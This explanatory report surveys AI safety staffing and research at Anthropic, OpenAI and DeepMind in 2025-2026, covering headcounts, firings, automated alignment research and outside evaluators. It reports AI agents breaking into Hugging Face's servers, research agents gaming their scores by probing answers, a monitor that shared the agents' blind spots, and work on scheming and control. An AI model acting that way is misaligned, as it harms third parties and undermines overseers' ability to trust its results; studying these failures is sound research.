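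Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many AI company staff work on safety and suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's second-hand summary of the column, puts her count at about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which would be 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. The summary also lists about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but gives no separate number for Anthropic. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 between them.

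The count of 200 people at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with McAleese's 15, or with the 16 who Kokotajlo thought were left in August 2024. OpenAI may have hired more since then, but the larger count probably also includes people who work on things like preventing misuse of ChatGPT. Mentat points out that the count does not define a safety role. OpenAI can look either abandoned by safety researchers or well staffed, depending on which count is used.

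Even so, the counts are good enough to rule out the most alarming reading of the 55% estimate, that Anthropic employs 55% of the whole field. McAleese found 564 people outside Anthropic, so Anthropic would need about 690 safety researchers to reach that share, nearly twice as many as Olson apparently found at all four labs. If Anthropic employed all 170 people left over from Olson's count, it would still have only 23% of the field. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic employed between 7% and 25% of the people doing technical safety work in 2025 and early 2026. Its share of the most experienced people is probably higher, and it may well employ more than half of those within effective altruism. Its share of the field may have grown since, given how fast the company has been hiring.

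### Safety researchers at other organisations

OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) called this the latest in a long line of exits by senior safety staff. OpenAI did not plan to replace him directly, and one executive would take charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The change could give safety staff more influence over how OpenAI builds its models, or it could leave them without a senior person whose only job is safety. The reorganization doesn't show whether the number of safety researchers went up or down. Several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic by then (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

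In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. OpenAI had brought in METR after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

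OpenAI did not give details of the alleged breach, so it is hard to judge who is right. Three people would be 1.5% of a safety staff of 200 but a fifth of a staff of 15. The firings may matter more for their effect on the remaining staff. In a joint letter, the three who were fired said they feared that OpenAI's handling of the matter had made its staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, OpenAI may find it harder to keep its safety researchers, and Anthropic is an obvious place for them to go.

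DeepMind has the other large safety group at a frontier lab, with 30 or 40 people on the narrow definition. Zeki's data show that DeepMind has become worse at attracting and keeping researchers in general, but they don't show whether this is true of its safety teams. Even in the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two researchers or engineers for each one who left.

Most of the people in McAleese's count work outside the frontier labs, many of them in groups of ten or fewer. These employers have trouble matching the labs' pay. Barnes has written that METR competes directly with the labs for staff, and that rising pay at AI companies makes recruiting harder. A small organisation can also lose much of its expertise when one or two people leave, even though their departure barely changes a count of the whole field.

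People leave Anthropic as well. According to SignalFire, a fifth of Anthropic's new employees had left by the end of their second year, and about one in nine of the engineers who moved between Anthropic and OpenAI went to OpenAI. Schulman and Coxon are among those who left Anthropic. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risks in the days after Coxon resigned over fears of human extinction.

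## Whether the labs' approaches to safety have become more alike

Two labs can differ in the safety problems they study, the methods they use, or their assumptions about what could go wrong. For example, both might study deception, but one might read the reasoning a model writes down while the other examines the model's internal activity. Or they might run the same tests but disagree about the danger, because one expects models to plot against their developers and the other mostly expects models to make mistakes.

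These differences matter because researchers at one lab can catch what researchers at another miss. Suppose a safety test misses 10% of the serious flaws in a model. If a second test also misses 10%, and its misses are unrelated to the first test's, only 1% of flaws get past both (0.10 × 0.10). Running the first test twice still misses 10%. Real pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. If half of the flaws each test misses are ones that neither can catch, about 5.3% get past both, so the second test catches slightly less than half of what the first missed.

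Two labs working on the same problem is therefore no cause for alarm, since that is how researchers check a result. The danger comes from shared assumptions about which flaws to look for, but these are hard to observe, and most of the evidence concerns problems and methods.

### The Superalignment agenda after 2024

Leike's best-documented result at Anthropic covers two of the three research lines he announced when he joined, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu, Leike and two colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine AI agents running on Claude looked for better weak-to-strong training methods. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting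 four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because they put in a combined 800 hours and were free to invent new methods. They also cheated in ways that none of the authors had predicted. For example, they worked out some correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up. One of the best methods, when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

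*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader task for agents, reducing ten known failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Leike was not an author, but Wen and Kirchner had both worked with him on the April study, and Kirchner was one of the people Goldman named as leaving OpenAI in 2024. Teams of five agents proposed training methods, trained a small model for about half an hour at a time, and tried to raise its scores on several safety tests. The researchers hid one more test for each failure from the agents. The agents' top method improved on the original model's score on all ten hidden tests, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

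For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Anthropic also says it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

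Both studies offer small-scale evidence on the effects of monoculture. In the April study, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, and a team whose members started from different directions did much better. In the August study, the variety of ideas fell slightly while scores kept rising, and starting from a human researcher's idea didn't help. So the evidence that variety helps is mixed, at least when an automatic score can separate good ideas from bad ones.

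Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from May 2026, argues that automated research of this kind could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, giving everyone false confidence that a model is safe. In the August study, the agents and the monitor that approved their code ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor provided little independent checking. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, but the monitor may have missed some because it shared the agents' blind spots. The hidden tests offered better protection because they didn't depend on the monitor's judgment.

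There is less to report on scalable oversight, Leike's third topic. Anthropic presents the April study as a contribution to it. Leike has also worked on unsupervised elicitation, which draws out a model's skills without human labels. A method for this appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in June 2025, and it addresses the same difficulty as scalable oversight by doing without human judgment. In July 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers built AI agents to uncover hidden goals in test models. These agents are closer to what Leike described in 2024, though they may not have come from his team.

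OpenAI gave up its 2023 plan but kept parts of the agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, found no named successor to the Superalignment team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. OpenAI still had an alignment team, and its publications included work on monitoring models' reasoning for misbehaviour, which continues the automated searches in the 2023 plan, and on training models not to scheme, or work covertly against their developers. The review listed no OpenAI work on weak-to-strong generalization, but the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and listed only some outputs, so they may have missed such work.

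OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but broadened it. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2023 plan was to automate alignment research in particular. A general AI researcher could do that too, but it could equally speed up work on making models more capable.

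### One programme from each lab

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, is a method for predicting how a new model will behave after release. Researchers replay earlier conversations with the new model, using privacy protections, and estimate from its responses how often it will misbehave. The conversations resemble ordinary use, so the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI also simulates the tools that coding agents use, so that a test can't affect live systems.

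Google DeepMind has put more effort into what its researchers call pragmatic interpretability. Interpretability once aimed mainly to reverse-engineer a model completely and explain how its parts produce its behaviour. The pragmatic version starts from a specific safety problem, such as detecting a hidden goal, and uses the simplest tool that might help. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, these tools include probes, which look for a particular signal in a model's internal activity, and steering, which alters that activity to change the model's behaviour. Researchers then test the tools on practical stand-in tasks.

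The table compares these with Anthropic's automated researchers. The last column is an inference from how each programme works.

| Lab | Problem | Method | What has to be true for it to work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Known failures, such as deception | AI agents invent and test training methods | The tests measure the failures well |
| OpenAI | Misbehaviour after release | Replaying past conversations with a new model | Future use resembles past use |
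| Google DeepMind | Hidden goals and similar dangers | Simple tools for reading and changing a model's internal activity | A partial view of the model is enough |

These programmes have different weaknesses, so one could catch problems that another misses. For example, replaying old conversations is unlikely to reveal a danger that appears only when people use a model in a new way. OpenAI ran into a problem like this in 2026 with a model trained to work on long tasks. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use had exposed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

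Comparing only one programme from each lab exaggerates their differences. DeepMind also has teams for automated alignment research and for "amplified oversight", another name for scalable oversight. Anthropic used simple probes to detect deliberately planted bad behaviour as early as April 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind now all work on some version of most of these problems, though with differing amounts of effort.

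The labs' models still behave differently. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at Schulman's company, Thinking Machines Lab, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Different training methods probably explain some of these differences. Anthropic uses a written constitution, while OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. But models from the same company sometimes disagreed too, so different answers don't always mean different approaches to safety.

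### Counting the research

The best baseline is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). It covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the single category that fits best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
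| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Almost two thirds of the papers fell into the first two categories, so the labs' published work was already fairly narrow before Leike could have had much effect at Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers (12 of 17 according to the text, although the table lists 19). The study left out unpublished research, and its search missed some relevant DeepMind work on groups of interacting AI systems.

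The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety covered the whole field from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the reviewers collected more than 3,000 links, kept about 800, and sorted them into about 70 research agendas. They listed 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Seventy agendas is a lot for a field described as a monoculture, though many of them could rest on the same assumptions. The review's *Orthodox Problems*, which matches agendas to a list of basic alignment problems, shows 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address the worry that capable systems will resist correction or shutdown.

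The three labs seem to study more similar problems than they did in mid-2024, at least in AI control, where the change is clearest. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from any of the three, but a year later Arb Research named them all among the organisations working on it. Deliberately misaligned test models have also become common at Anthropic, which released a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours in March 2026. The figures in the 2024 and 2025 reviews can't be compared directly, because the reviews used different categories and chose their material differently.

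### Contact between the labs

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Another lab's tests might catch this sort of weakness, though OpenAI may already have known about it.

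Contact of this kind can also make the labs' methods more alike. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic wanted the exercise to help "establish production-ready best practices." If both companies adopt each other's best tests, each will catch more flaws, but they will be more likely to miss the same ones. Sharing tests is worthwhile when a lab's own tests are poor, but becomes less so as the tests improve and most of the remaining flaws are ones nobody thought to look for.

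Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has also promised, in its February 2026 safety policy, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it works better and costs about the same. They welcome this as support for a "race to the top". Eleven other companies had already adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's, and many had modelled theirs on Anthropic's. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

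Outside evaluators could provide more independent checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use them. But the company can limit what they publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report.

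Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment frontier companies made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff such access, which it announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

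Two of the OpenAI pilots have quite different tasks:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will study training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of the models, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will report to both the company and the public.

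The Transluce pilot is the more direct check for blind spots because it examines what OpenAI's tests fail to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR's presence at both companies makes them easier to compare, but a mistake in its approach could affect both assessments. It therefore helps that OpenAI brought in three other organisations.

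### Whether the whole field is insular

If safety researchers everywhere share the same training, funders and friends, moving some of them from Anthropic to DeepMind won't make their ideas much more varied. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues this in detail. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the field outside the labs, including the programmes that train new alignment researchers. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism does not come from outside the field. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, have friends and partners in the field, and publish on LessWrong or elsewhere without formal peer review.

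The article's best example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, Anthropic can shape what people study without employing them, and counting its staff would underestimate its influence. But researchers can still object publicly, as Hendrycks did, or change course, as DeepMind did when it pulled back from some of this work in late 2025.

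Others think the field has too narrow a view of the dangers. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that research on AI safety and AI ethics is largely separate, with safety researchers concentrating on scheming and existential risk and ethics researchers on bias and other present harms. Drexler, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that safety researchers assume any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and a drive to survive. He said this assumption "approaches dogma". If he is right, every lab's tests could miss dangers from systems that work differently.

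The 2024 project *Big Picture AI Safety* provides some evidence against this. Its interviewer spoke to 17 experts and met more opposition to the standard views than expected. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the experts were split on many important questions. Seventeen people is a small sample, and experts who disagree about strategy can still use the same methods. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that everyone in the field thinks alike. Insularity seems a real problem for the field, mostly because outsiders have little chance to challenge its work, and it would remain a problem even if safety researchers were not concentrated at Anthropic.

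### What made the labs more alike

Leike and his former colleagues may have made Anthropic's research more like OpenAI's, but most of the similarities have other explanations. The labs build similar models, which fail in similar ways. After models that write out their reasoning became common, all three labs published work in 2025 on whether people can trust and monitor that reasoning. They would probably have done so even if nobody had changed jobs.

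Commercial incentives also push the labs toward similar safety work. Delaney and colleagues noted that work on human feedback also makes models more helpful, which gives every company a reason to do it. They expected companies to have less interest in areas such as safety by design, which offers little immediate benefit to their products.

Open publication can spread an idea without anyone changing employer. For example, researchers at Redwood, a non-profit, did much of the early work on AI control. Anthropic has also released the software behind its automated researchers so that others can use it. Shared training programmes probably spread ideas too, since a new researcher may learn the same methods whichever lab hires them, but neither review measured this.

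Nobody seems to have compared what researchers worked on before and after they moved, which would be the most direct test. Leike's case suggests that a move can broaden the new employer's research. Anthropic had published on scalable oversight in 2022, before he arrived, but weak-to-strong generalization had been an OpenAI project, and the 2026 study at Anthropic used OpenAI's 2023 method as one of its baselines. Anthropic gained a line of research that OpenAI no longer seems to emphasise, so Leike's move may have made the two labs less alike on this topic.
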